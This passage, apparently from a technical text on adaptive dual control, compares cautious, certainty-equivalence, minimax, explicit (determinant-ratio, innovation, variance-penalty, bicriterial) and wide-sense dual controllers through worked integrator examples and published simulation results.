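Engineers often raise P artificially so that the estimator responds more strongly to new data. A forgetting factor raises P at every step, while covariance resetting replaces it with a large value on a schedule or after a run of large prediction errors. Neither method makes the data more informative.

Without excitation, forgetting can make some variances in the covariance matrix P grow without bound, which *SIFt-RLS* (2024) calls covariance windup. Windup can end in a burst in a certainty-equivalence controller, and it can worsen turn-off in a cautious controller because the control law also depends on P.

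In the running example, with a forgetting factor of 0.98 and y and b̂ held constant, P rises from 1 to about 4.3 in a hundred steps, and the input shrinks to less than a quarter of its original size.

A reset can have this effect in a single step. Suppose b̂ = 1, P = 0.01 and y = 1, so the cautious input is −0.99. Resetting P to 10 shrinks the input to −0.09, and the next measurement lowers P only to 9.2. A certainty-equivalence controller would keep its input at −1 after the same reset, and one measurement would lower P to 0.9. Resetting therefore works much better with a controller that ignores P, or with a test signal that starts at the same time.

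Several newer estimators keep P bounded by changing how they forget old data. *Adaptive Koopman Predictive Control without Persistent Excitation via Matrix Normal Invariant Priors* (2026) compares some of them with ordinary forgetting, for linear models built from chosen functions of a nonlinear plant's state. A bound on P limits the damage from windup, but the controller still needs informative inputs to bring P down. *Covariance-Regulated Recursive Koopman Learning for Nonlinear Systems with Uncertain Time-Varying Dynamics* (2026) warns that P becomes a less reliable measure of the actual estimation error once such mechanisms adjust it. This matters particularly for cautious control, because a controller that uses the adjusted P may be too cautious or not cautious enough.

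### Randomisation derived from a worst-case problem

In the devices above, the designer decides in advance that the input should be random or large. In a worst-case version of dual control, random inputs can emerge from the optimisation itself. The plant is

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + w(t)

where x is the state and w is a disturbance with no assumed distribution. The problem is a game. The controller chooses u from past states and inputs, while an opponent chooses the disturbances and the unknown model parameters to make the cost as high as possible. To stop the opponent from winning with enormous disturbances, the cost includes a charge of γ² for each unit of squared disturbance. If the controller can keep the result bounded, the accumulated control cost never exceeds γ² times the total squared disturbance plus a constant that depends on the starting state. A smaller γ is a stronger guarantee,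 and below some critical value no controller can provide it.

Rantzer (2025), in *Minimax Optimal Adaptive Control for Systems on Cones*, found exact solutions to Bellman's equation for some problems of this type, which avoids the grid that limits the stochastic version. Rantzer (2026), in *Minimax optimal dual control*, derived an explicit controller for plants with a single input. It is a deterministic certainty-equivalence controller when the data are sufficient, and it adds a random term to improve excitation when they are not. Its lower limit on the mean-square input comes from the solution rather than from a design choice.

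A one-dimensional case of a theorem in *On Minimax Optimal Dual Control for Fully Actuated Systems* (2025) shows where the randomness comes from. Suppose the current state x is 1 and the next state is ±x ± u + w, with both signs unknown. Each combination of signs has a score, which is lower when larger disturbances are needed to reconcile it with the data. If all the scores are equal and w is ignored, a fixed input of −1 takes the state to 0 when the signs agree and to 2 or −2 when they differ, so the worst squared state is 4. Choosing between −1 and +1 by coin toss gives an expected square of 2 for every combination. Zero input would give 1, but the theorem contains a second term that rules it out by penalising a mean-square input below x².

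As evidence accumulates, the coin becomes biased. If the combinations with equal signs have a score of 1 and the others −1, the best choice is to apply −1 with probability 3/4 and +1 with probability 1/4. At scores of 2 and −2, the controller always applies −1, the certainty-equivalence input. The mean-square input stays at 1 throughout, but the input's sign becomes more predictable.

This lower limit is proportional to the size of the state, so it is zero at the target, where Åström's optimal controller for the integrator still probes. That controller also doesn't need a coin toss to choose its input. Given a belief about the gain, the expected loss from a random input is an average over the inputs it might take, and the best of these does at least as well as the average. Randomising helps only against an opponent who has to choose the signs without knowing the result of the toss. A designer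 with a credible belief about the gain may prefer to use that belief.

The 2026 controller also requires the designer to know A, so the only uncertainty is in how the input acts on the state. The theory therefore doesn't cover even the simple plant with a and b both unknown. Rantzer demonstrates the controller on a simulated second-order plant, not on real equipment.

Worst-case dual control can also work without randomisation. Kjellqvist (2024), in *Minimax dual control with finite-dimensional information state*, studied an integrator with a known gain of 1 and a sensor that measures only the distance from the target, |x|, and not the side. This resembles pointing an antenna by signal strength. The sign of x becomes less certain as control improves, and at x = 0 the information is lost. A controller that minimises only the current cost fails to stabilise this plant.

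Kjellqvist's controller compares the smallest disturbances that would explain the data under each sign. It then applies an input of size 0.7|x|, directed to reduce |x| if the more plausible sign is correct. This guarantees that the total of x² + u² is less than 16 times the total squared disturbance, plus a constant. The controller adds no separate test signal, because its input is large enough to reveal a wrong guess. Apart from the disturbance, a correct guess reduces |x| to 0.3 times its previous value and a wrong one increases it to 1.7 times, so the next measurement usually shows whether the guess was right.

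## Rewarding information in the one-step cost

The designer can add a term to the one-step cost to reward a better next estimate, instead of overriding the cautious controller with a test signal or an input floor. The controller then accepts some extra error to improve the estimate, but still plans only one step ahead. Królikowski and Horla, in *Dual Controllers for Discrete-Time Stochastic Amplitude-Constrained Systems*, class such a design as explicit dual control, as opposed to implicit dual control, which approximates the optimal problem.

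*Adaptive dual control* (Wittenmark, 2002) requires the added term to depend on the input that the controller is about to choose and to reflect the quality of the parameter estimates. A time delay can easily violate the first requirement. Ismail (2001), in a thesis on control in the pulp and paper industry, models a wood-chip refiner in which an input takes three samples to affect the motor load. The next measurement therefore does not depend on the present input, and rewarding the quality of the next estimate would not affect the controller's choice. The term must instead refer to the first estimate that the input can change.

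### The determinant ratio

When there are several unknown parameters, the determinant of P summarises the overall uncertainty in one number. Ritschel suggests rewarding the ratio of the determinant before the measurement to the determinant after it. This ratio is 1 if the controller learns nothing, and it grows as the uncertainty shrinks. The cost is

J = E[error² − ρ det P(t)/det P(t+1)]

where ρ is the weight on information. The ratio has a simple form. The least-squares update divides the determinant by exactly 1 + φᵀPφ, so this is the ratio. For the integrator it is 1 + P u², and the cost becomes

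J = (y + b̂u)² + P u² + 1 − ρ(1 + P u²)

The reward cancels a fraction ρ of the penalty for an uncertain gain. Setting the slope to zero gives

u = −b̂ y / (b̂² + (1 − ρ)P)

Setting ρ = 0 gives the cautious controller, and ρ = 1 gives certainty equivalence. In the running example (y = 1, b̂ = 0.1, P = 1), the weight has the following effect.

| ρ | Input | P after the measurement | Expected y² before noise |
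|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.099 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| 0.5 | −0.196 | 0.963 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | −0.909 | 0.548 | 1.65 |
| 0.98 | −3.33 | 0.083 | 11.6 |
| 1 | −10 | 0.010 | 100 |

The input hardly changes over the lower half of ρ's range, and most of the change happens above 0.9. Once ρ reaches 1 + b̂²/P, which is 1.01 here, the cost has no minimum, because a larger input always adds more reward than error. At ρ = 1.05 the formula still gives an input, +2.5, but this input maximizes the cost. A program that allows ρ above 1 needs to check the sign of the denominator and limit the input.

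The reward makes turn-off much less likely. With a drift variance of 0.02 and P = 1, the cautious controller reduced P only when the output was more than 1.44 from its target. With ρ = 0.9, that distance falls to 0.16, and noise alone moves the output farther than that in about seven of every eight steps.

The controller can still turn off, because its input is proportional to both b̂ and y. If the estimate is exactly zero and ρ is below 1, it stays turned off, just as a cautious controller does. If the output is on target, it applies no input, although the optimal controller would probe.

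The same derivation works for several parameters. For the plant with a and b both unknown and target 0, the law is

u = −(â b̂ + (1 − ρ)p_ab) y / (b̂² + (1 − ρ)p_b)

so the reward also weakens the covariance term. With â = 1, b̂ = 0.1, p_b = 1, p_ab = −0.5 and y = 1, the cautious input was +0.40. With ρ = 0.9 it is −0.45.

### A different label in the Danish notes

Ritschel's lecture notes give the same cost but a control law in which ρ = 0 means certainty equivalence, ρ = −1 means caution, and any positive ρ means active learning. For the integrator that law is

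u = −b̂ y / (b̂² − ρP)

The difference comes from the first term of the cost. Leaving out the variance term P u², so that only the squared predicted error (y + b̂u)² remains, gives the law in the notes. Caution then has to come from the added term, which must have a negative weight. Keeping the variance, as the stated cost requires, shifts ρ by one, so a ρ of 0.9 here corresponds to −0.1 in the notes.

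The two versions describe the same family of controllers, but the notes' label of "active learning" for positive values can mislead. In the running example, the optimal input for a long task is about −1.4, which requires ρ = 0.94 on the scale used here, or −0.06 in the notes. Positive values in the notes give inputs larger in magnitude than the −10 of certainty equivalence.

### Rewarding surprise

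Milito, Padilla and colleagues at the Venezuelan Institute for Scientific Research used a different approach to derive essentially the same controller in *Dual control through innovations* (1980) and *An innovations approach to dual control* (1982). The innovation is another name for the prediction error. Their cost subtracts a multiple of the innovation's variance from the squared control error, on the idea that a controller learns little from an outcome it can predict accurately.

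For the integrator, the prediction error, or innovation, is (b − b̂)u + e. When the noise variance is 1, the innovation variance is P u² + 1, which equals the determinant ratio, so the two rewards lead to the same input. When the noise variance is 4, the innovation variance is 4 + P u² and the determinant ratio is 1 + P u²/4. To produce the same input, the weight on the determinant ratio must then be four times as large, while the weight on the innovation variance stays the same.

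The equivalence holds only when the input cannot affect the noise. It fails in the earlier example, where the sensor becomes noisier as the state moves away from zero. The innovation variance is about 3 at an expected state of 0 and about 7 at an expected state of 2, so rewarding it would favour the second position, where most of the variance is noise. The determinant ratio correctly favours the first position, with a value of 3 compared with 1.4 at the second.

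Milito and colleagues obtained an explicit formula and described its performance in simulation as quasi-optimal. Fabri and Bugeja extended the method to nonlinear plants with several inputs and outputs in *Unscented Transform-based Dual Adaptive Control of Nonlinear MIMO Systems*. Two neural networks, with 65 parameters in total, learn how the plant responds. The weight ranges only from caution to certainty equivalence, as ρ does between 0 and 1, so the cost always has a minimum.

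In one simulated run, the plant had to follow a reference signal of about one unit. The certainty-equivalence controller overshot by more than two units at the start, and the cautious controller did practically nothing for the first 0.3 seconds. The dual controller, with a weight of 0.7, avoided both problems. Fabri and Bugeja warn that a single run is only indicative, but report that the dual controller did consistently better than the non-dual ones in repeated simulations.

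### The variance of the next gain estimate

The determinant ratio overstates the value of very large inputs. In the running example, raising the input from 0 to 1 in size lowers P from 1 to 0.5, and raising it from 1 to 2 lowers P only to 0.2. Yet the ratio rises by 1 in the first case and by 3 in the second. The alternative is to penalise the variance that remains:

J = (y + b̂u)² + P u² + 1 + λ P/(1 + P u²)

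Wittenmark (1975) introduced a controller of this type in *An Active Suboptimal Dual Controller for Systems with Stochastic Parameters*. Ismail explains that such a controller usually penalises only the variance of the leading gain, because uncertainty in that parameter turns the controller off. An input can lower the last term by at most λP, so the cost has a minimum for every λ.

At b̂ = 0 the best input has a simple form. If λP is at most 1, it is zero. If λP is greater than 1, the best inputs satisfy

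P u² = √(λP) − 1

and the positive and negative solutions are equally good. The controller therefore probes even with a zero estimate, as long as P exceeds 1/λ. This gives the designer a way to read the weight: 1/λ is the gain variance that the controller will tolerate when it has no idea of the gain's sign.

The next table compares the two designs with the optimal long-horizon law for the integrator at y = 1 and P = 1. The weights ρ = 0.94 and λ = 8 make both designs match the optimal input at b̂ = 0.1.

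| Estimate b̂ | Optimal, long horizon | Determinant ratio, ρ = 0.94 | Next gain variance, λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 0 | −1.4 | 0 | −1.4 |
| 0.1 | −1.4 | −1.4 | −1.4 |
| 0.5 | −1.5 | −1.6 | −1.4 |
| 1 | −1.2 | −0.9 | −1.3 |
| 2 | −0.51 | −0.49 | −0.86 |

The variance penalty does much better near zero, where turn-off is most likely, but it probes too hard when the estimate is good. Performance also depends on the output. At y = 10 and b̂ = 0.1, the optimal input is about −4.1, and the variance penalty gives −1.8. The determinant ratio gives −14 because its input is proportional to the error, and this nearly triples the expected squared output compared with no input.

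Ritschel also lists a version that penalises the ratio of the new gain variance to the old one. In the running example it gives the same input, because P is 1. When the estimate is near zero, a penalty on the variance itself no longer makes the controller probe once P falls below 1/λ, whereas a penalty on the ratio keeps it probing for the same proportional reduction in variance, however accurate the estimate already is.

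The case with two steps left shows most clearly why penalizing the next variance should work. When the estimate is good, the expected cost of the last step is roughly 1 plus the next variance multiplied by (y/b̂)², so the right weight is about (y/b̂)². With y = 1 and b̂ = 2, that is only 0.25 for each remaining step, so λ = 8 is excessive for these values.

Ismail reports that in simulations Wittenmark's controller came close to the optimal one for low-order systems but did worse for more complex ones. Ismail says that Lindoff, Holst and Wittenmark explained this in *Analysis of Approximations to Dual Control* (1999) by showing that the controller's cost approximates the optimal two-step cost well when the plant is of low order and some other conditions hold. Lindoff and colleagues themselves think a successful approximation depends mainly on being able to consider how the parameters will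 change. A cost with a fixed λ on the next variance can do very little of this.

### Two minima and a quadratic approximation

With the variance penalty, the best input has no simple formula when b̂ is not zero, and the cost can have two minima. In the running example with λ = 2, one minimum is at −0.72, with a cost of 3.70, and the other is at +0.54, with a cost of 3.95. A peak at +0.11 separates them, so a downhill search that starts at +0.2 will end at the worse minimum.

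The usual remedy for a cost that is hard to minimize is a Taylor expansion, which approximates the cost near a chosen input by a parabola whose minimum is easy to find. Expanding around the cautious input, the obvious choice, fails here because the cost curves downwards at −0.099. The parabola therefore has no minimum, only a maximum at +0.12, close to the true peak.

Elevitch (1983), in *An Approximate Analytic Control Law for an Active Suboptimal Dual Controller*, and Wittenmark and Elevitch (1985), in *An Adaptive Control Algorithm with Dual Features*, worked on a better approximation, which Ismail sets out. It treats the cost as a quadratic part, whose minimum is the cautious input, plus the penalty λP/(1 + P u²), which is highest at u = 0. The lowest point of the whole cost lies on the same side of zero as the cautious input. The procedure is:

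1. On that side, find the input where the penalty changes from curving downwards to curving upwards. For the integrator this is where P u² = 1/3, which gives −0.577. Beyond it the whole cost curves upwards.
2. Compute the cost there, which is 3.72. Then find the larger input at which the quadratic part alone reaches the same value, which is −1.41.
3. Expand the cost around the midpoint of the two inputs, −0.99, and take the minimum of the resulting parabola.

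The result is −0.73, compared with the exact value of −0.72. Ismail reports that in simulations the approximation generally gave results close to those of numerical minimisation. The approximation needs a rule for the case b̂ = 0, because the cautious input is then zero and doesn't indicate which side to choose.

For a single input, a modern processor can evaluate the cost at a few hundred points and pick the lowest. An explicit formula is more useful when there are many coupled inputs. Ismail derived one for a paper coater with a row of actuators across the sheet, but kept numerical minimisation for the chip refiner. The refiner's cost was more complicated because the refiner's gain changes sign when the pad of pulp between the plates collapses. Ismail shaped the error term of the cost to suit that nonlinearity and added the variance penalty, so the controller needed no separate rules for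 recovering from a collapse.

### A band around the cautious input

With a weighted sum, it is hard to predict how much extra error the controller will accept for information. *Survey of adaptive dual control methods* (Filatov and Unbehauen, 2000) classifies the approaches to dual control tried since the early 1960s. Filatov and Unbehauen's own approach, bicriterial synthesis, uses separate costs for control error and information and handles them in order. The controller first finds the cautious input, u_c, then chooses the input within a band around u_c that yields the most information. The width of the band depends on how uncertain the estimates are.

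Królikowski and Horla set the half-width of the band to η times the trace of P, where η is the designer's probing weight. If the measure of information is the innovation variance, the second stage needs no search. This variance is a parabola in u that opens upwards, so within any band it is highest at one of the two ends. For the models here the rule is

u = u_c + η trace(P) sign(p_b u_c + ψᵀp)

For the integrator, the sign is the sign of u_c and the trace is P. With η = 0.2, the band in the running example extends from −0.299 to 0.101. The controller applies −0.299, which lowers P to 0.92 and raises the expected squared output, before noise is added, from 0.99 to 1.03. With η = 1, it applies −1.10, which lowers P to 0.45 and raises the expected squared output to 2.00.

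With several parameters, the most informative input in the band is not always the largest. In the earlier case, the covariance between a and b is −0.5 and the cautious input is +0.40. The measurement yields the least information at an input of +0.5, where the errors in the two estimates cancel as much as possible. If the half-width is 0.2, the band runs from +0.20 to +0.60, and the controller chooses +0.20 because it is further from +0.5.

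The method has some practical advantages over a weighted sum. A minimum exists for every value of η, and there are no merely local minima. For the integrator, the designer knows that each probe adds exactly (b̂² + P)η²P² to the expected squared output, an amount that falls quickly as P does. The method also keeps probing when the output is on target. If the estimate is exactly zero, the program must pick a side of the band arbitrarily, as it must with an input floor.

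When the gain drifts, the designs behave differently in the worst case for turn-off. Suppose that q = 0.02, P starts at 1 and the estimate stays at zero. P then grows without limit under the determinant ratio with ρ below 1. It settles near 0.16 under the variance penalty with λ = 8. Under the bicriterial rule, it settles near 0.85 with η = 0.2 and near 0.38 with η = 1.

### A simulated comparison

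Królikowski and Horla compared an innovation-based controller, a bicriterial controller, a two-step dual controller and certainty equivalence on the same simulated plant. The plant had two output weights and two input weights, all constant. The initial estimates were half the true values, each with a variance of 10. The target switched between +3 and −3, and each run lasted 1,000 steps. They tested noise variances of 0.05 and 0.1, and limits on the size of the input from 0.2 to 2. The lowest limit, 0.2, was the smallest that allowed the output to reach the target.

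All the controllers performed comparably except one version of the two-step controller. Certainty equivalence, the simplest of them, did about as well as the two explicit dual controllers. The differences shrank further as the input limit tightened, presumably because the controllers then often applied the same limiting value.

Probing has little chance to improve control of this plant. The parameters never change, and the frequent jumps in the target excite the plant anyway, so every controller probably learned the parameters early in the run. The innovation-based controller also used a weight of 0.98, which leaves only a fiftieth of the usual caution, so it was close to certainty equivalence by design. The result is therefore weak evidence about plants with a drifting gain and a steady target, where cautious control is most likely to turn off. Królikowski and Horla add that in earlier work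 the innovation-based controller often performed nearly as well as a much more elaborate method that approximates the Bellman equation.

### Choosing the weight

These designs all need little computation. The determinant ratio, the innovation and the bicriterial rule need one line of algebra beyond the cautious law, and the variance penalty needs a short search. The difficulty is choosing the weight, which the designer has to supply because it is not part of Feldbaum's problem.

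Published weights are a poor guide to choosing a new one. In the running example, Fabri and Bugeja's weight of 0.7 gives an input of −0.32, while Królikowski and Horla's 0.98 gives −3.3. Królikowski and Horla found their controller quite sensitive to the weight. Ismail says that the weight on the variance penalty must be chosen carefully and that nobody had determined an optimal value for it.

Some weights also depend on the units. If an engineer starts recording the input in hundredths of the old unit, every input value becomes 100 times as large, the gain becomes a hundredth of its old value, and P becomes a ten-thousandth. The weight ρ stays the same because P u² does not change, but λ must be 10,000 times as large to produce the same physical input, and η must be a million times as large. With several parameters, the trace in the bicriterial rule adds variances in different units, so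 changing the units can also change which parameter dominates the width of the band. Scaling the inputs and outputs to comparable ranges before choosing a weight avoids much of this problem.

The right weight also depends on how much of the task remains. At b̂ = 0, y = 1 and P = 1, the variance penalty reproduces the optimal input with λ = 1.4 when two steps are left and with λ of about 8 when many are left. With one step left, the right value is zero. A constant weight that suits a long task can do worse than cautious control in a short one. For example, the determinant ratio with ρ = 0.9 gives a first input of −0.909 and an expected total of about 5.0 over two steps, slightly more than the cautious controller's 4.96. If the task has a definite end, the weight should fall towards zero as the end approaches.

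For a task with no definite end, the practical way to choose the weight is by simulation. The designer draws many gains from the initial belief, lets them drift as the real gain might, and compares the total cost under several weights, including ρ = 0 or λ = 0 to test plain cautious control. The simulations should cover a range of drift assumptions beyond the designer's best guess, since the best weight may depend on the drift. Wide-sense dual control avoids this search by estimating the value of information from its effect on several later steps, but it needs more computation at every step.

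## Wide-sense dual control: pricing caution and probing over several steps

The designer of an explicit dual controller has to choose how much weight to give information. Tse, Bar-Shalom and Meier (1973), in *Wide-sense adaptive dual control for nonlinear stochastic systems*, proposed a method that calculates this weight at every step from the cost of the remaining steps. For each candidate input, the controller forecasts the uncertainty at every later decision and how much it will add to the cost. The term "wide-sense" comes from statistics, where it describes properties that involve only means and covariances.

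### Evaluating a candidate input

The wide-sense controller keeps only the mean and covariance matrix, Σ, of its belief instead of the entire probability distribution. It also treats unknown parameters as extra states. For the integrator, the enlarged state is the pair (y, b), where b is constant. The enlarged plant is nonlinear because b multiplies u, even though the original plant is linear. If the sensor is noisy, the controller has to approximate even the mean and covariance, for instance with an extended Kalman filter, which linearises the plant around the latest estimate.

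At each step t, the controller works as follows:

1. It takes a trial input u(t) and predicts the mean and covariance of the state at t+1.
2. Starting from the predicted mean, it plans the rest of the task as if its estimates were exact and there were no more noise. The planned inputs and outputs form the nominal trajectory.
3. It expands the cost of the remaining steps to second order in the deviations from this trajectory, which arise from noise and from errors in the estimates. A backward recursion, like the one in ordinary linear-quadratic control, gives the best corrections to the nominal inputs and their expected cost.
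4. It computes how the covariance will shrink along the nominal trajectory as measurements arrive.
5. It adds up the expected cost, repeats the calculation for other trial inputs, and applies the best one.

After the next measurement, the controller starts again from step 1. It never applies the nominal inputs, which serve only to estimate the cost-to-go. Tse, Tether and colleagues (1972) therefore call them "fictitious" in *Dual Control and Identification Methods for Avionic Systems*, a report for the US Air Force.

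The controller can carry out step 4 without guessing future measurements because the covariance in the linearised filter, as in the integrator's update, does not depend on the measured values. Decision theorists call this kind of forecast preposterior analysis.

### The deterministic, caution and probing terms

The expected cost of a trial input has three parts, which Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, write out explicitly. The deterministic part, J_D, is the cost of the trial input and the nominal trajectory. The other two are

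J_C = ½ tr[S(t+1) Σ(t+1|t)] + ½ sum over j of tr[S(j+1) N]

J_P = ½ sum over j of tr[W(j) Σ(j|j)]

Both sums run over the later decisions, from t+1 to the last. Σ(t+1|t) is the covariance the controller predicts for the next step before it takes that step's measurement. Σ(j|j) is the covariance just after the measurement at step j, when the controller has to choose u(j). N is the covariance of the noise. With a single uncertain quantity, each trace is a weight times a variance.

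The weight S measures how steeply the remaining cost rises with the square of a deviation, assuming the controller can observe and correct the deviation. The first trace in the caution term, J_C, applies this weight to the current uncertainty, carried forward one step. For the integrator, this includes P u², the quantity that makes a cautious controller shrink its input. The second trace applies S to the noise of later steps.

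The trial input cannot reduce the controller's current uncertainty about b or the uncertainty from future noise. It can only change how much they add to J_C, because a large input magnifies an error in b and S depends on the nominal trajectory. Minimizing J_C therefore usually makes the controller less aggressive.

In the probing term, J_P, the weight W(j) measures how strongly the remaining parameter uncertainty affects the cost at decision j. If a parameter differs slightly from its estimate, the best input shifts, and using the original input raises the cost. W(j) is how far the best input shifts per unit of parameter error, squared and multiplied by the curvature of the cost in the input. Half of W(j) times the variance is then approximately the value of information, meaning the expected saving if the controller learned the true value just before decision j. This approximation is accurate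 only for small errors. W(j) is never negative when the nominal inputs are optimal for the noise-free problem.

For a linear plant with known coefficients and a linear sensor, neither W nor the covariances depend on the input, so J_P is constant, which agrees with the 1974 theorem. Bar-Shalom (1981), in *Stochastic dynamic programming*, used the relative sizes of these three terms to classify control problems.

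### A two-step example in which caution dominates

Bar-Shalom and Tse tested the method on a plant with a known constant disturbance:

y(t+1) = 0.7 y(t) + b u(t) + 3.5 + e(t)

The output starts at 0, the noise variance is 0.2, and the controller chooses two inputs. The cost is half the sum of y(1)², y(2)², r u(0)² and r u(1)², where r is the penalty on the input. In Case I, r is 1 and the gain has estimate −0.5 and variance 0.5. With no control, the constant would push the output to 3.5 and then to 5.95 on average, so a positive input probably helps.

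With a trial input of 1.33, the nominal output after the first step is 2.84 and the nominal second input is 2.19. The measurement will reduce the variance of the gain from 0.5 to 0.092. A small error in the gain estimate would shift the best second input by about 2.63 times that error. The curvature of the cost in that input is 1.25, so W is 1.25 × 2.63², or 8.7, and the probing term is half of 8.7 × 0.092, or 0.40. The same calculation for other inputs gives the following table.

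| First input | Deterministic | Caution | Probing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.29 | −0.89 | 2.55 | 21.94 |
| 1.33 | 16.94 | 1.53 | 0.40 | 18.86 |
| 1.63 | 16.51 | 2.20 | 0.27 | 18.98 |
| 2.53 | 15.96 | 4.52 | 0.11 | 20.58 |

The deterministic part is lowest at 2.53, the certainty-equivalence input. Reducing the input to 1.33 raises the deterministic part by 0.98 and the probing term by 0.29, but it lowers the caution term by 2.99. The wide-sense controller therefore chooses 1.33. (The caution term can be negative because S assumes that the second input will correct for the gain's true value. The probing term then adds back the cost of not knowing that value exactly.)

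To find the true costs, Bar-Shalom and Tse simulated 10,000 runs for each first input. In each run they drew a gain from the initial belief, updated the estimate after the first step, and applied the cautious input at the second step, where it is optimal. They searched over first inputs and found the optimum at 1.63. The average cost was 18.16 with certainty equivalence, 17.35 with the wide-sense input and 17.23 with the optimum. The wide-sense controller avoided most of the excess cost of certainty equivalence but was a little too cautious.

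### A gain estimate of zero

In Case IV, the gain estimate is 0 and r is 0.2. Four other methods choose a first input of zero: certainty equivalence, open-loop optimal feedback, and two learning algorithms by the economists Elizabeth MacRae and Gregory Chow. The simulated cost was 24.10.

We can check this number by hand. With u(0) = 0, the first output has mean 3.5 and variance 0.2, so its expected square is 12.45. The measurement contains no information about the gain, so the estimate stays at zero and the second input is also zero. The second output has mean 0.7 × 3.5 + 3.5 = 5.95 and variance 0.49 × 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.298, so its expected square is 35.70. The average of the two expected squares is 24.075, which differs from the number above by much less than the sampling error of 0.078.

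The wide-sense controller applied an input of 2.40 and reduced the cost to 18.70. The optimum was 17.60, at an input of 1.67. By symmetry, inputs of −2.40 and −1.67 would have given the same respective costs. The controller probed even though its estimate did not indicate the right direction, as the method was meant to make it do.

The three terms show why it probed too hard. Near b = 0, the best second input is approximately −5.95 b/0.2, or −29.75 b, and the curvature is 0.2. W is therefore 0.2 × 29.75², or 177, about twenty times its value in Case I. The total approximate cost is

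24.075 + 0.4725 u² − 44.25 [1 − 1/(1 + 2.5 u²)]

which is lowest at u = ±2.39. Its value there is −14.6, which is impossible for a sum of squares. The expansion treats the best second input as proportional to b, but the exact formula is −5.95 b/(0.2 + b²). At one standard deviation, b = 0.71, the proportional rule gives −21 and the exact formula −6.0. The approximation therefore predicts that this probe will save 38.7, whereas in the simulation it saved 5.4.

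### Open-loop optimal feedback

In the other six cases, the wide-sense controller had a higher average cost than open-loop optimal feedback, a much simpler method that Stuart Dreyfus described in 1964. At each step, the simpler method plans all the remaining inputs as if it would receive no more measurements, choosing the sequence with the lowest expected cost under its current belief. It then applies the first input, takes a measurement, updates its belief and plans again. Klenske and Hennig point out that the name misleads modern readers because the controller does use feedback. Its plan can treat the unknown gain as a single constant, unlike that of a multi-step cautious controller that redraws the gain at every step.

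| Case | Certainty equivalence | Open-loop optimal feedback | Wide-sense | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 18.16 | 17.24 | 17.35 | 17.23 |
| II | 17.18 | 12.53 | 12.65 | 12.50 |
| III | 18.47 | 14.55 | 15.07 | 14.54 |
| IV | 24.10 | 24.10 | 18.70 | 17.60 |
| V | 2.11 | 1.89 | 1.93 | 1.88 |
| VI | 1.56 | 1.41 | 1.42 | 1.41 |
| VII | 0.656 | 0.633 | 0.681 | 0.605 |

Bar-Shalom and Tse attributed open-loop optimal feedback's good performance to the short horizon and to accidental learning. With only two steps, there is little time to use extra information. The constant disturbance also forces any sensible controller to act, and the action reveals the gain. In Case I, open-loop optimal feedback applies an input of 1.71 only to oppose the disturbance, but this input also reduces the gain's variance from 0.5 to 0.06. It learns nothing only in Case IV, because it applies no input there.

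Accidental learning does not explain why the wide-sense inputs were below the optimum in all six cases. The largest shortfall relative to the optimum was in Case VII, where the first output carries no penalty and probing therefore adds little to the loss. The optimal first input was 0.85, but the wide-sense controller used 0.08 and performed worse than even certainty equivalence.

The second-order expansion is again responsible. With r = 0.2, the size of the best second input is proportional to |b|/(0.2 + b²), which peaks at |b| = 0.45. The estimate is −0.5, close to the peak, so a small error in b hardly changes the best input and W is only about 0.04. Larger errors do change it and are quite likely with a standard deviation of 0.71, but the expansion does not capture their effect. The method can therefore undervalue information as well as overvalue it.

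### Longer tasks

The method did much better in longer tasks with several unknown parameters. Tse reported simulations of two twenty-step tasks, with twenty runs each, for a third-order plant with six unknown parameters. In the interception problem, only one component of the final state has to reach a target, while in the soft landing all three do.

| Average cost | Parameters known | Certainty equivalence | Wide-sense |
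|---|---|---|---|
| Interception | 6 | 114 | 14 |
| Soft landing | 15 | 104 | 28 |

Although the soft landing is the harder task, certainty equivalence had a slightly lower cost there than in the interception. Tse attributed this to accidental learning. In the interception, the certainty-equivalence controller could wait almost until the end before acting, so it had little information about the gains when it needed it. In the landing it had to act earlier, and the larger inputs improved its estimates. The wide-sense controller used more energy at the start of both tasks, and more in the landing than in the interception.

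The forecast of future covariances also lets the controller account for when measurements will be available. In a smaller test, with two unknown parameters and twenty steps, Tse and colleagues compared a sensor that worked throughout with one that stopped after step 14. With full measurements, the average cost was 34.7 for certainty equivalence and 32.0 for the wide-sense controller. With the early cut-off, the averages were 309 and 74.5. The wide-sense controller probed harder at the start because its covariance forecast included the cut-off. The size of the advantage is uncertain, since these averages come from only ten runs and one certainty-equivalence run had a cost of 1,882.

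These longer tests show a large advantage over certainty equivalence, but not how much of it came from probing rather than caution, because none of them included a cautious controller or open-loop optimal feedback.

### Computing time

A complete run of the twenty-step, six-parameter task took 45 seconds on a Univac 1108 mainframe, or about two seconds per decision. Certainty equivalence took 6 seconds, and optimal control with known parameters took 3. Tse noted that nobody had optimised the program and suggested economics as a suitable field, because decisions there are hours or days apart. Two seconds per decision was too slow for an aircraft, but a modern processor would probably need only a small fraction of a second.

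The controller evaluates only the current belief state, so it does not need the grid that makes exact dynamic programming impossible for such a plant.

Most of the computation goes into the search, because every trial input needs its own nominal trajectory and covariance forecast. Tse and colleagues started at the certainty-equivalence input, moved in the direction that lowered the cost, and fitted a parabola to the last three points. This can end at the wrong minimum. With one input, J_D and J_C are often parabolas, but J_P is a ratio of two quadratics, so the total cost can have two minima. *Comparison of Policy Functions from the Optimal Learning and Adaptive Control Frameworks* (Amman and Kendrick, 2008) instead evaluates the cost from −10 to 10 in steps of 0.001.

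### Dependence on the nominal trajectory

The usual nominal trajectory comes from certainty equivalence, which is unreliable when the gain estimate is poor. The running example (y = 1, b̂ = 0.1, P = 1) shows the effect with two steps left. Without the factors of one half, the approximate cost is

(1 + 0.1u)² + (u² + 2) + 100(1 + 0.1u)²/(1 + u²)

where the three terms are the deterministic, caution and probing parts. If u = 0, the nominal second input is −10, and the probing term is 100 because it assumes that the controller really will act that boldly while still uncertain about the gain. The approximate total is 103, compared with a true total of 4.98 when the second input is cautious.

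The approximate cost is lowest at u = −2.8, more than five times the optimal first input of −0.51. The true expected total cost at −2.8 is about 11.4, more than twice the cautious controller's 4.96. For this very uncertain gain and short task, wide-sense control therefore prevents turn-off but performs worse than cautious control. Using a nominal input of zero doesn't help, because the approximate cost then falls without limit as the first input grows.

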